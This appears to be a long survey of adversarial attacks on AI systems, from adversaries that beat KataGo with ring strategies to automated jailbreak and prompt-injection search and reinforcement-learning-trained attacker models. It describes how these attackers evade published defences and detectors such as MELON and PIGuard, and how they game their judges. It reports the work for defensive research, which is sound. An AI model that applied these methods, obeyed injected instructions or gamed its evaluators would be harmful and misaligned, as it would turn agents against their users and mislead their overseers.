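$$R_p(\nu) = \min\{\, C(\alpha) : w(\alpha, \nu) \ge 1 - p \,\},$$

where $C(\alpha)$ is the computing power needed to train adversary $\alpha$, and $w(\alpha,\nu)$ is the share of games it wins while using no more computing power per move than the victim. With $p = 0.5$, this can never exceed the cost of training the victim, because a second copy of the victim would win half the games. Any attack that researchers find gives only an upper limit, since there may be a cheaper one.

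Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results improve when it searches for longer. A natural baseline is the victim's improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps less against the adversary than against the copy, the victim is bad at correcting the mistakes the adversary exploits.

No tested version of KataGo was human-robust. Against the ring attacks, an amateur could capture the adversary's weak group inside the ring before losing the ring. The strongest adversaries also passed the yardstick test from the attacker's side, because KataGo needed more search to beat them than to beat itself.

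### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had added only a few adversarial examples by hand, so Tseng and colleagues tested retraining more fully. They trained the 2022 version of KataGo against the original adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued alternating for nine rounds.

In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. This split was a compromise, because in trials too little self-play often made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go and too much slowed its progress against the adversary. The final version lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo at equal search but was still clearly superhuman. It also kept its resistance to earlier adversaries, because its training data still included the games against them.

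In every round of defence, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was trained to beat. It rarely reached 100%, which is odd for a superhuman program facing an opponent that beginners can beat.

The researchers then trained one more adversary against the final KataGo. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also beat all the earlier versions from the experiment at 4,096 visits, so the weakness it exploited had probably been there all along, and eight rounds of attacks had failed to expose it.

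This adversary had an unusual advantage because it had trained against every intermediate version of the victim. An outsider would normally see only the finished program, so Tseng and colleagues tested two new adversaries under that condition. One started from the early version that had also led to the gift attack. With less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final KataGo, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It used a ring again, but left many of its own stones open to immediate capture. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing some of them, but it played a routine connecting move and lost the ring.

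At 4,096 visits, however, this adversary won only 4% of games and had stopped improving. The other fresh adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Retraining had therefore helped considerably against an outsider, provided KataGo could search for long enough. The protection may not last, because an adversary's progress in training is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred days of graphics-card time, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

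### Why the lessons don't carry over

All the adversaries from the nine rounds captured rings, but they differed in where they built the rings and in the stones inside. A person who understood one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to stop the others, but KataGo had to learn to stop each one more or less separately.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains why there are so many ring positions to learn. The ring may have a large eye (an enclosed empty space), a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring's connections may be solid or loose, and it may be racing to capture another group, making eyes, or both. Those choices alone give 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations, before counting the size of the ring or the liberties of each group. An adversary needs only one combination that works, and once it has found one, it has little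 incentive to look for others.

Adding examples to the training works better when a weakness is narrow. KataGo's developers, for instance, had added examples of a complicated opening called the "flying dagger". Tseng and colleagues trained their own Go program without those examples, and it lost a game to a professional in that opening.

They had built that program to test Wu's suggestion that convolution causes the weakness. It used a vision transformer instead and learned entirely from its own games. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the third, which involved the flying dagger. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on the experiment, estimates that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

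The original ring adversary won 2.5% of games against the program at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The program also misjudged a ring on an 11 by 11 board, where distance should matter less. In a position that Black was winning, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning with 512 visits. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced that estimate to 1.7%.

So convolution can't be the main cause, although a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which both players share the same misjudgements. They infer this by elimination, but all the vulnerable programs also use deep networks and tree search, and no comparable program trained without self-play was available to test.

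Self-play might explain how the weakness arose, but it doesn't explain why the weakness survived retraining. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo played a large share of its games against an opponent that built rings and still didn't learn the general idea, so a lack of examples is only part of the problem.

### What attack and defence cost

Whether attackers have the advantage in computing power depends on whether one counts KataGo's original training. The last adversary of the nine rounds had used 26% as much computing power as the final KataGo, counting everything from the start of training, but most of KataGo's total went into learning Go. The nine rounds of defence took 282 days on a V100 graphics card, while the nine rounds of attack took 5,114 days, about 18 times as much.

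But the attacker can reuse earlier work. Fine-tuning the adversary that beat the May 2024 KataGo took 293 days on the same card, because it started from the 2023 adversary. Its full training took 3,671 days, or 9% of KataGo's compute. These percentages can mean little on their own. In the transformer experiment, the adversary used 467% as much compute as the victim, mainly because the victim had trained for such a short time.

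The 18-to-1 ratio means that a developer can defend against a known attack with relatively little compute, but finding the attacks first takes much more. Tseng and colleagues ran into this limit. Several of their adversaries from the middle rounds made slow progress and trained only against a KataGo with very little search, so the next round of defence may have had little to learn from them. Nine rounds with more compute might have produced a stronger defence.

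### Other remedies

Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program on enough attacks may protect it fully, if researchers can find the attacks more efficiently. They suggest latent adversarial training, which disturbs the values inside the network instead of searching for a whole game that leads to failure. They would also like training methods that generalise from fewer examples, which would help more if the developer's account of the many kinds of ring is right.

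Wu sounds less hopeful about adding examples. In an interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying research problem remains unsolved. He expects that some configuration with a large enough ring and the right other details will always make the network fail.

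KataGo's public training run added a larger network in April 2026 and has produced more than 95 million training games. The project has since released transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than a convolutional network given the same computing power, so the design has evidently improved. But their experiment gives no reason to think that switching to transformers alone will remove the weakness to rings.

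Another approach is to train against a varied population of opponents, so that strange strategies turn up during training. In the Street Fighter experiments, this made policies harder to exploit but did not make them safe. Tseng and colleagues also mention DeepNash, which looks for an approximate Nash equilibrium and has worked in the board game Stratego. Stratego has a far larger game tree than Go, so the size of Go's game tree does not necessarily rule the method out.

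Newer work tries to find varied weaknesses without training an adversary for each one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, from December 2025, describes MADRID, which searches for situations that make a given policy fail. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different solutions instead of refining a single best one, and needs neither gradients nor training. A related method, MAESTRO, chooses opponents and environments together when training a two-player agent, since an opponent may be dangerous only in certain environments. Both address the problem that limited the nine-round experiment, where each adversary took a lot of computation to train and found only one way to win. Neither has yet been tested as a defence for a superhuman Go program against a newly trained adversary.

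## Jailbreak search as black-box optimisation

A language model takes in text instead of pixels or Go positions, but Nasr and colleagues regard jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of the same problem that researchers have studied in image classifiers for a decade. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a set of tests for language models, writes the jailbreaking version in one line:

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{JUDGE}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\, G\big) = \text{True}.$$

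Here $G$ is the attacker's goal, such as an answer to a forbidden question, and $\mathrm{LLM}(P)$ is the victim's reply to the prompt $P$. The set $\mathcal{T}^*$ contains all texts of any length, built from tokens (words or word fragments). The corresponding problem for an image classifier is to find an image within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original that it mislabels.

The comparison assumes that the victim's weights stay fixed, the attacker can choose any input, each query returns useful feedback, and the attacker can measure success. If these assumptions hold, the attacker can leave the search to an optimiser without understanding why the victim fails.

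### The loop that the attacks share

Nasr and colleagues describe an attack on a language model as a loop of four steps:

1. Propose: produce one or more candidate inputs.
2. Score: send them to the victim and rate the results.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: use what the results revealed to change how the next candidates arise.

Square Attack, the random search with coloured squares, also fits this loop. It proposes a square, scores the altered image by the classifier's margin, selects the better image and updates the size of the next square. A person who tries one prompt after another follows the loop too. Almost any trial and error fits the loop, so fitting it is weak evidence that two attacks are alike, and the details of each step matter more.

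| Attack | What the attacker varies | Feedback | Constraint | What the attack remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Pixel values of one image | Class scores, or estimates of them from labels | Maximum change to each pixel value | The current image |
| Boundary Attack | A misclassified image | The label | The label must stay wrong while the image moves closer to the original | The current image and step sizes |
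| Malware agent | A series of edits to a file | The detector's label | The program must still work | Policy weights, reusable on other files |
| Go adversary | Moves in a game | The victim's moves and the result, plus move probabilities with grey-box access | The rules of Go | Network weights, reusable in other games |
| Prompt search | The wording of a prompt or of planted text | The victim's reply or actions, and often a judge's score | Almost none for a jailbreak; for an injection, where the attacker can write | Past attempts with their scores, sometimes a list of strategies |

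Prompt search differs most in its feedback. A label shows only that an attempt failed, while a reply may also show why, and an attacking language model can read it. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that, with the same number of queries, an attacking model succeeded more often when it could revise each attempt after seeing the result than when its attempts were independent. The advantage grew with the number of queries. This agrees with Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that more informative replies help only attacks that use them.

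### Small steps and distance limits

NES can change a pixel value by 0.01, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't move a prompt one hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient with respect to those numbers. But the gradient usually points to a place between tokens, and the nearest real token may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts the effect of switching to it.

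*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measured how much the gradient helps in greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard white-box attack that uses the gradient to choose which tokens to replace. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, GCG succeeded about 25% of the time, compared with about 33% for a version that chose the replacements at random. The test covered one model and two groups of tasks, so the safest reading is that the gradient made no clear difference. Access to the weights therefore seems to help much less against a language model than against an image classifier, and even attackers who have the weights may do better with black-box search.

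Jailbreaks also have no distance limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on the difficulty of measuring progress in this field, that a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble an original input, because the developer wants the model to refuse however the request is worded. The attacker can therefore search all texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ texts of just 20 tokens.

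Without a limit, the formula has trivial solutions. A user could paste in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which would satisfy many judges but give the user nothing new. Wallace and colleagues reject such attacks, including requests to translate forbidden content already in the prompt. Prompt injection has a more natural limit because the attacker controls only certain places, such as one e-mail or web page. Like the rules of Go, this limit comes from the situation rather than from a researcher's choice of $\varepsilon$.

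The assumption that the victim stays fixed is also only partly true. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update commercial models unannounced, so an attack may stop working for reasons outsiders can't see. Even with fixed weights, a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can fail once and succeed the next time. Hofer and colleagues' best attack on GPT-5 succeeded in only 4.7% of runs, but it broke 30% of tasks at least once in several separate attempts, which is the more relevant figure for an attacker who can retry.

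### Judges and their errors

The judge of a jailbreak is often another language model, and it can be wrong in two ways. A judge's precision is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags. If $s$ is the true success rate, the reported rate is

$$s_{\text{reported}} = s \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would score an attack with a true success rate of 50% at 58%. Three general chat models had recalls between 0.06 and 0.65, and the one with the lowest recall would score the same attack below 4%.

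Changing the judge can change which victim model looks weaker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that a rule-based judge gave a score of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the same jailbreak scored 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Searching makes these errors worse because the optimiser selects whatever the judge accepts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in a thousand as a successful jailbreak. An attack that tries 1,000 variants then has a 63% chance of at least one false success, even if the victim model refuses every time.

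*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports this problem in real attacks. Of 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, human labellers considered only 1,437 harmful, about 22%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which samples huge numbers of variants, came last after a correction for the judge's precision. On a balanced selection of the replies, four other judges did little better than guessing. That result probably exaggerates how bad judges are in general, because the sample excluded replies that the first judge had passed as safe, including all the obvious refusals it recognised. But in the labellers' view, the replies did not become more harmful as the attacks continued optimising, so some of the apparent progress was only in satisfying the judge.

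Nasr and colleagues had the same problem. One of their attackers learned to raise its score by exploiting a known quirk of language models unrelated to the defence under test, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. As a further precaution, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also submits each request in its original form to measure how many unsafe replies the model gives without any attack.

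Success can be measured fairly well in prompt injection, and much better than in jailbreaks. AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated e-mail, banking, travel and workplace chat, runs a program to check whether the agent sent the e-mail or moved the money. Hofer and colleagues used a judge to guide their search and this program to decide the final result. The judge recognised every real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported on Qwen3-4B were real, and 29.4% on GPT-5.

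### Families of prompt search

Token-level attacks such as GCG replace individual tokens and usually produce a string that makes no sense to a person. They are slow. Nasr and colleagues cite a standard version that sends the victim model 256,000 candidates to optimise one 20-token string. The strings also tend to work only on related models. Hofer and colleagues found that strings that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

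Another family of methods uses one language model to write attacks on another. The attacking model proposes a text, receives the victim's reply and a judge's score, and rewrites the text. Some versions follow several lines of attack at once and drop the weakest. Hofer and colleagues tested one of these, and it succeeded on Qwen3-4B about 45% of the time, compared with 24% for GCG, even though GCG had access to the weights. Its texts were readable and worked more like social engineering, the manipulation fraudsters use on people. An unusual weakness of the method is that developers train many models not to write attacks. Some of the attacking models refused to write them, and some wrote injections that warned the victim not to trust them.

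Evolutionary attacks keep a population of candidates, and a language model produces altered versions of the better ones. Nasr and colleagues used a variant that keeps candidates of different kinds, so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. They doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much. Results can depend heavily on the attacking model, though. When Hofer and colleagues searched for a single text that would work across many tasks, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker raised success on Qwen3-4B from 10.7% to 45.2%.

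Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, replaced the single attacking model with teams of agents that share notes and a ranking of their best attempts. The agents can also carry successful strategies from one task to the next. With Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the test, as the attacker, the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of attacks when the agents had no stored strategies and 5% when they could add to their stored strategies as they went. This amortises the search without training, because the attacker reuses written notes instead of learned weights.

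### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues used these methods, together with an attacking model they trained by reinforcement learning, against 12 defences from other researchers and companies. The original reports on most of these defences gave attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence and mostly kept its original tests, so the results don't rank the defences against each other.

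| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | 95% or more |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adds a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | over 80% |
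| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

(The number for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the victim did the attacker's task instead of the user's.)

Knowing how a defence works can help the search evade it. MELON, for example, runs the agent twice, the second time without the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. The search found some texts by luck that worked only in the first run and so raised no alarm, but once it had a description of MELON, it found such texts deliberately.

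PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other detectors, but it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the completion rate fell from 74% without a defence to 39% with PIGuard.

The results also depend on the underlying model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the same search succeeded on 75% of tasks with no defence, 56% with Model Armor, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues' claim that defences based on prompting add no robustness is nearly true on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where Spotlighting reduced the success rate only from 100% to 99%. The drop from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini is harder to dismiss, even with only 80 tasks, although they expect that a larger budget would raise the success rate there too.

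### People against algorithms

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people tried to plant instructions that would divert an AI agent, and together they succeeded in every scenario. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time in the 29 scenarios it also attempted, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

Comparing 100% with 69% overstates how well individual people did, because the first figure pools a whole crowd's attempts and the second comes from one run of the search algorithm. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. Two did worse than the search, and the best succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, a small lead over the search that several independent runs might have closed.

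Using evidence from 2024, Rando and colleagues took the success of human attackers as a sign that attacking language models differs from attacking image classifiers, where algorithms find the worst-case image far better than any person could. In 2026, Wallace and colleagues reused scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, replacing the human-written attacks with new ones written by OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write an attack without testing it, and better when it could query the victim model first. GPT-Red, a model trained specifically to attack, did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still discover kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

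Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks collected from human contestants now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Those are old attacks replayed on new models, so the same people might still succeed if they could try again. Automated search still worked when the agent teams tried, in 100 artificial scenarios, to make each model take an action unrelated to its user's request. With a limit of 320 queries per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66% of scenarios, and the six other models each resisted in at most 10%.

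These results probably overstate the danger to users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections Google runs outside the model, and most of the unwanted actions were harmless, so a victim had less reason to be suspicious. In a smaller AgentDojo test on an older Gemini model with the protections on, their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

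Nasr and colleagues argue that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence, instead of the fixed list of known attacks that many developers use. Their clearest evidence comes from GPT-5 Mini with no defence, where AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded but the search succeeded on 75% of tasks. If a developer had added a useless defence to this model and tested it with only the standard attack, the defence would have appeared to work perfectly.

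Others have since found the same gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack for defences that had low rates on fixed tests. Results also depend on the attacker's strength. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models within 150 queries, but only 87% of attacks by Argon itself. A model with a perfect score may therefore become vulnerable when a stronger attacking model is released.

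A failed attack is also hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, tried an adaptive attack on it, but the optimiser never received a signal that distinguished better candidates from worse ones. The paper therefore does not treat the failed runs as evidence of robustness and claims protection only against fixed attacks. Failed white-box attacks on image classifiers with masked gradients had earlier been mistaken for evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove that it is robust.

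*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups meant to keep an AI system from revealing secrets. An adaptive attacker eventually broke every one that relied on the model to protect itself. The exception used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Such code can check for a secret specified in advance, but it can't recognise harmful advice in the same way.

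Other systems make an agent plan its actions before it reads any outside material, so planted text can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues excluded these systems because their design would have blocked the attacks in most scenarios, though they note that such systems can handle fewer tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing protections that operate outside the model against an attacker who knows all their rules, and describes the likely outcome as unknown.

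### The objection about computing power

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power. One objection is that few real attackers have such resources, so a defence that fails against such an attacker may still stop most attacks in practice. Rando and colleagues discuss the related view that several imperfect layers of protection may make failures rare enough. They accept that newer models are harder to attack on average, but warn that rare failures matter more as models become more capable.

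Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the system and has ample computing power, because otherwise a defence may look strong only because the attacker was weak. Nasr and colleagues agree that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can perform, whereas an attacker can buy a day on a cluster of graphics cards.

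Their own results are a better answer to the objection than the principle is. Successful searches on AgentDojo took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. These medians exclude failed searches, but they show that many of the defences failed against fairly little effort. The attacking model was a large commercial one, but an attacker can rent such a model without owning special hardware.

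The objection is more convincing for stronger victim models. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 87% to 66% when the limit rose from 150 queries to 320, so a service that detected an attacker and stopped the queries early would prevent many of the successes. It would still need to address the 13% of scenarios in which the attack succeeded within the first 150 queries.

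## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to attack other models

Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce texts like the ones that worked. In a prompt search, the model can take its past failures as input, but its weights stay fixed. Nasr and colleagues used an attacker trained with reinforcement learning alongside their searches. Most work on such attackers is red teaming, or attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does.

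Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that one language model could write test cases that made another misbehave, and reinforcement learning was among the methods they tried. Curiosity-driven red teaming, which followed, used PPO to train the attacker and rewarded it both for eliciting replies that a classifier scored as toxic and for varying its prompts. Guo, Shi and colleagues object in *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) that a toxicity score narrows what the attacker looks for. For instance, a calm, helpful explanation of something dangerous might not count as toxic. Later attackers usually have a specific goal instead, such as getting a model to answer a forbidden question or getting an AI agent to take an action it should not take.

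### Words or rewritings as actions

An attacker can write its text one word at a time. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, set up prompt injection this way for their attack, AutoInject. The state is

$$s_t = (g, c, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}),$$

where $g$ is the attacker's goal, $c$ is the user's task and $a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}$ are the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. There is no reward until the text is complete. The text then goes where the victim will read it, and a program checks whether the victim carried out the attacker's goal.

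This is an MDP, but an odd one, because the victim does nothing until the last step. A Go player gets an answer to every move, while this attacker writes the whole text before it gets any response. The policy gradient reflects this. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole text $x$, so the formula reduces to

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x \mid g, c)\big].$$

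The whole text counts as a single action, so the task is closer to a bandit problem than to a game. The reward also doesn't show which words mattered.

In the other approach, each action is a choice among kinds of rewriting. *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026) builds on RLbreaker, a 2024 attack that takes this approach. Its state is a list of numbers that summarises the current prompt. The action is one of five kinds of rewriting, such as shortening or rephrasing, and a separate language model does the writing. The victim replies, and the reward is the similarity between its reply and an answer from a model without safety training. An episode ends after five rewritings or once the similarity is high enough.

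A policy that chooses among only five actions can be very small. But like the malware agents with their fixed list of edits, it can only find attacks that those actions allow.

The victim responds at every step, but RLbreaker's state leaves the response out, so the policy picks the next rewriting without knowing whether the victim refused outright or nearly complied. Yoon and colleagues added a record of the last few attempts, including the reward and whether the reply was a refusal. They also let the policy give more weight to the attempts most relevant to the current prompt. The success rate rose from 37% to 96% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 4% to 85% on gpt-oss-20b, both open-weight models.

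The size of that gain is uncertain because the results vary erratically with the length of the record. On the Llama model, successful attacks took 10.5 queries on average with a record of three attempts, 17.9 with four and 6.3 with five. Separate training runs probably differ a lot.

*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) uses a bandit to choose among 164 strategies arranged in a tree, from broad approaches down to specific tactics. The bandit does not take the request as input. When a tactic works, the broader categories that contain it also get some credit. The best strategies depended heavily on the victim. One of the eight strategy families ranked first on DeepSeek V3.2 and last on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a good reason to learn the choice separately for each victim.

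### When almost every attempt fails

GRPO is the usual training algorithm here. Each text in a group written for the same task gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one text in ten succeeds, $\bar r$ is 0.1 and $\sigma_r$ is 0.3, so the success has an advantage of 3 and each failure has one of −1/3. If all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. With a success rate of one in 1,000, about 99% of groups are like that.

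AutoInject deals with this by adding an intermediate score. A second language model compares each new text with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to work, so two failed texts can receive different rewards. Chen and colleagues tested whether this score helps on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

| Version of AutoInject | Success on GPT-4.1-nano | Success on GPT-5-nano |
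|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison score | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

An untrained attacker that made repeated attempts did nearly as well as the complete method against the easier victim model. Training doubled the success rate against the harder one, but only when it used the comparison score.

Another remedy is to start with easier targets. Guo and colleagues made three weakened copies of their target model by training it on harmful text, then trained their attacker against the weakest copy first. RL-Hammer, an earlier prompt-injection attack, trains against an undefended model and a defended one at the same time. An outsider can't weaken a closed commercial model, so they would have to train their attacker against a substitute.

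Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, found that when successes are rare, ordinary GRPO trains the attacker to repeat the few texts that happened to work. Its texts grow more alike, and it stops exploring before it finds anything that works widely. *PISmith* adds a reward for unpredictable text only when variety falls too low, because a constant reward of this kind produces gibberish. It also gives successes more weight when they are rare.

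They tested these changes on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Ordinary GRPO produced an attacker that succeeded 5% of the time. Extra weight for successes raised this to 9%, the variety reward alone to 57%, and both together to 87%. Extra weight evidently helps little until the attacker explores enough to find successes it can learn from.

### Collapse onto one attack

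An attacker with a high average success rate may succeed on only a few kinds of request. Suppose one attacker succeeds on 1% of its attempts, whatever the kind of request. With 120 attempts per request, it will succeed at least once on about 70% of requests. A second attacker has a single trick that works half the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. Training on average reward favours the second attacker, because its average success rate is 5%, even though 120 attempts per request will succeed on only 10% of requests.

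A developer who wants to repair a model needs varied attacks, because training the model on many copies of the same attack teaches it little about others. Variety may not matter to an intruder who needs only one attack that works.

Guo and colleagues reward their attacker for prompts that differ from the rest of the group in wording and meaning. The attacker gets this bonus only if the prompt still pursues the original request, because otherwise it could earn the bonus by changing the subject. On all eight victim models, its prompts were more varied than those of any of the seven earlier methods tested. This result is less impressive because the final measure of variety was much like the one they had rewarded.

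A reward for variety can also ruin training, as it did in some runs in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), though it helped in others. The paper's best attacker trained on one victim averaged 37.8% success on unfamiliar goals, up from 20.87% before training, but the untrained model's successful attacks were still slightly more varied on average than those from the best trained models. *Active Attacks* (2025) changes the attacker's environment during training, whereas earlier work kept the victim and the scoring classifier fixed.

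Wallace and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's GPT-Red, found that their attacker collapsed to a narrow range of attacks when it faced a single defending model. Its attacks became more varied when they trained it against many defenders that resisted different attacks, because no single trick worked on all of them. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

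### Exploiting the judge

An attacker model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the victim model's weaknesses. This is worse than the same problem in a search, because training stores the exploit in the attacker's weights, where it can affect every later attack.

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh used one evaluator both to train TRAP's policy and to decide whether its attacks had succeeded. By that evaluator's scores, TRAP beat four other methods on six of seven victim models, and no method succeeded on the seventh. They then scored saved replies with nine judges, and no attack came first under all of them. On a shared set of replies, people rated 46% as successful jailbreaks. Eight of the judges gave rates ranging from 23% to 79%, and the ninth declined to judge part of the set.

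Researchers usually check whether an attacker has exploited its training judge by scoring the final attacks with a judge not used in training. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which describes an attack that chooses among several trained styles, cites good results under independent judges as a sign that its attacker had not done this. This is reasonable evidence, though different judges can make the same errors.

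Scoring an attacker with a judge it wasn't trained on can show how little it has learned. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trained its attacker on scores from the safety classifier Llama Guard 4. When OpenAI's moderation tool was the judge instead, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy was 84.0% after an attack by the trained attacker and 84.4% after an attack by an untrained one.

When a program decides whether a prompt injection worked, the problem mostly disappears. But the attacking model may still cheat by changing parts of the scenario that no real attacker would control. Wallace and colleagues used automatic checks to detect such attacks and gave them no reward.

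### Success rates

Guo and colleagues trained their attacker, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three stages. It first imitated 2,000 examples, then practised writing varied prompts that kept to the request, and finally attacked the weakened copies. It succeeded on 89.5% of requests to Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023, 62% of those to GPT-4o and 36% of those to Claude 3.5. The best earlier method reached 88.5%, 49% and 25%. Without the imitation stage, the attacker still succeeded on 53.5% of requests to GPT-4o and 31% to Claude 3.5, so reinforcement learning could find many attacks without examples.

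These success rates may not carry over to other tests. Guo and colleagues reported 58.5% on Llama 3 8B. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the released attacker against the same model and measured 6% with one attempt and 64.5% with 120. Guo and colleagues may have counted several attempts, but with a 6% chance of success on each, five independent attempts would produce at least one success only about 27% of the time. The prompts or the criteria for success probably differed too.

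The table gives results on AgentDojo for the prompt-injection attackers of 2026.

| Victim | Best hand-written template | AutoInject | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | – | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 48% | 64% | 81% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 11% | 24% | 38% |

AutoInject trains a new attacker for each combination of user task and injected task, using up to 260 queries for each one. PISmith is an amortised attack, trained once on AgentDojo's office tasks and then used on the whole benchmark, so its figures include tasks it had trained on. Yin and colleagues raised PISmith's single-attempt success rate on GPT-5-nano from 24% to 52% by adding training tasks from another benchmark, which suggests that the original rate was partly due to narrow training.

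The tests on MetaSecAlign provide stronger evidence that PISmith generalises. The attacker was trained on 100 examples of one kind of question, but it averaged 87% over 13 benchmarks, 12 of which were not in its training data. RL-Hammer averaged 48% with the same training data, and the best search method averaged 21%. On InjecAgent, an easier benchmark in which the agent makes a single decision, RL-Hammer reached 86% to 98% and PISmith 95% to 100%.

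Chen and colleagues also rewarded their attacker when the agent finished the user's own task, which makes an attack harder to notice. A real attacker usually couldn't see whether the agent had finished that task. When they tried Claude Haiku 4.5, it kept asking for clarification before acting, so AgentDojo's test, which expects the agent to act at once, didn't work on it. They suggest that training models to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions may be an effective defence.

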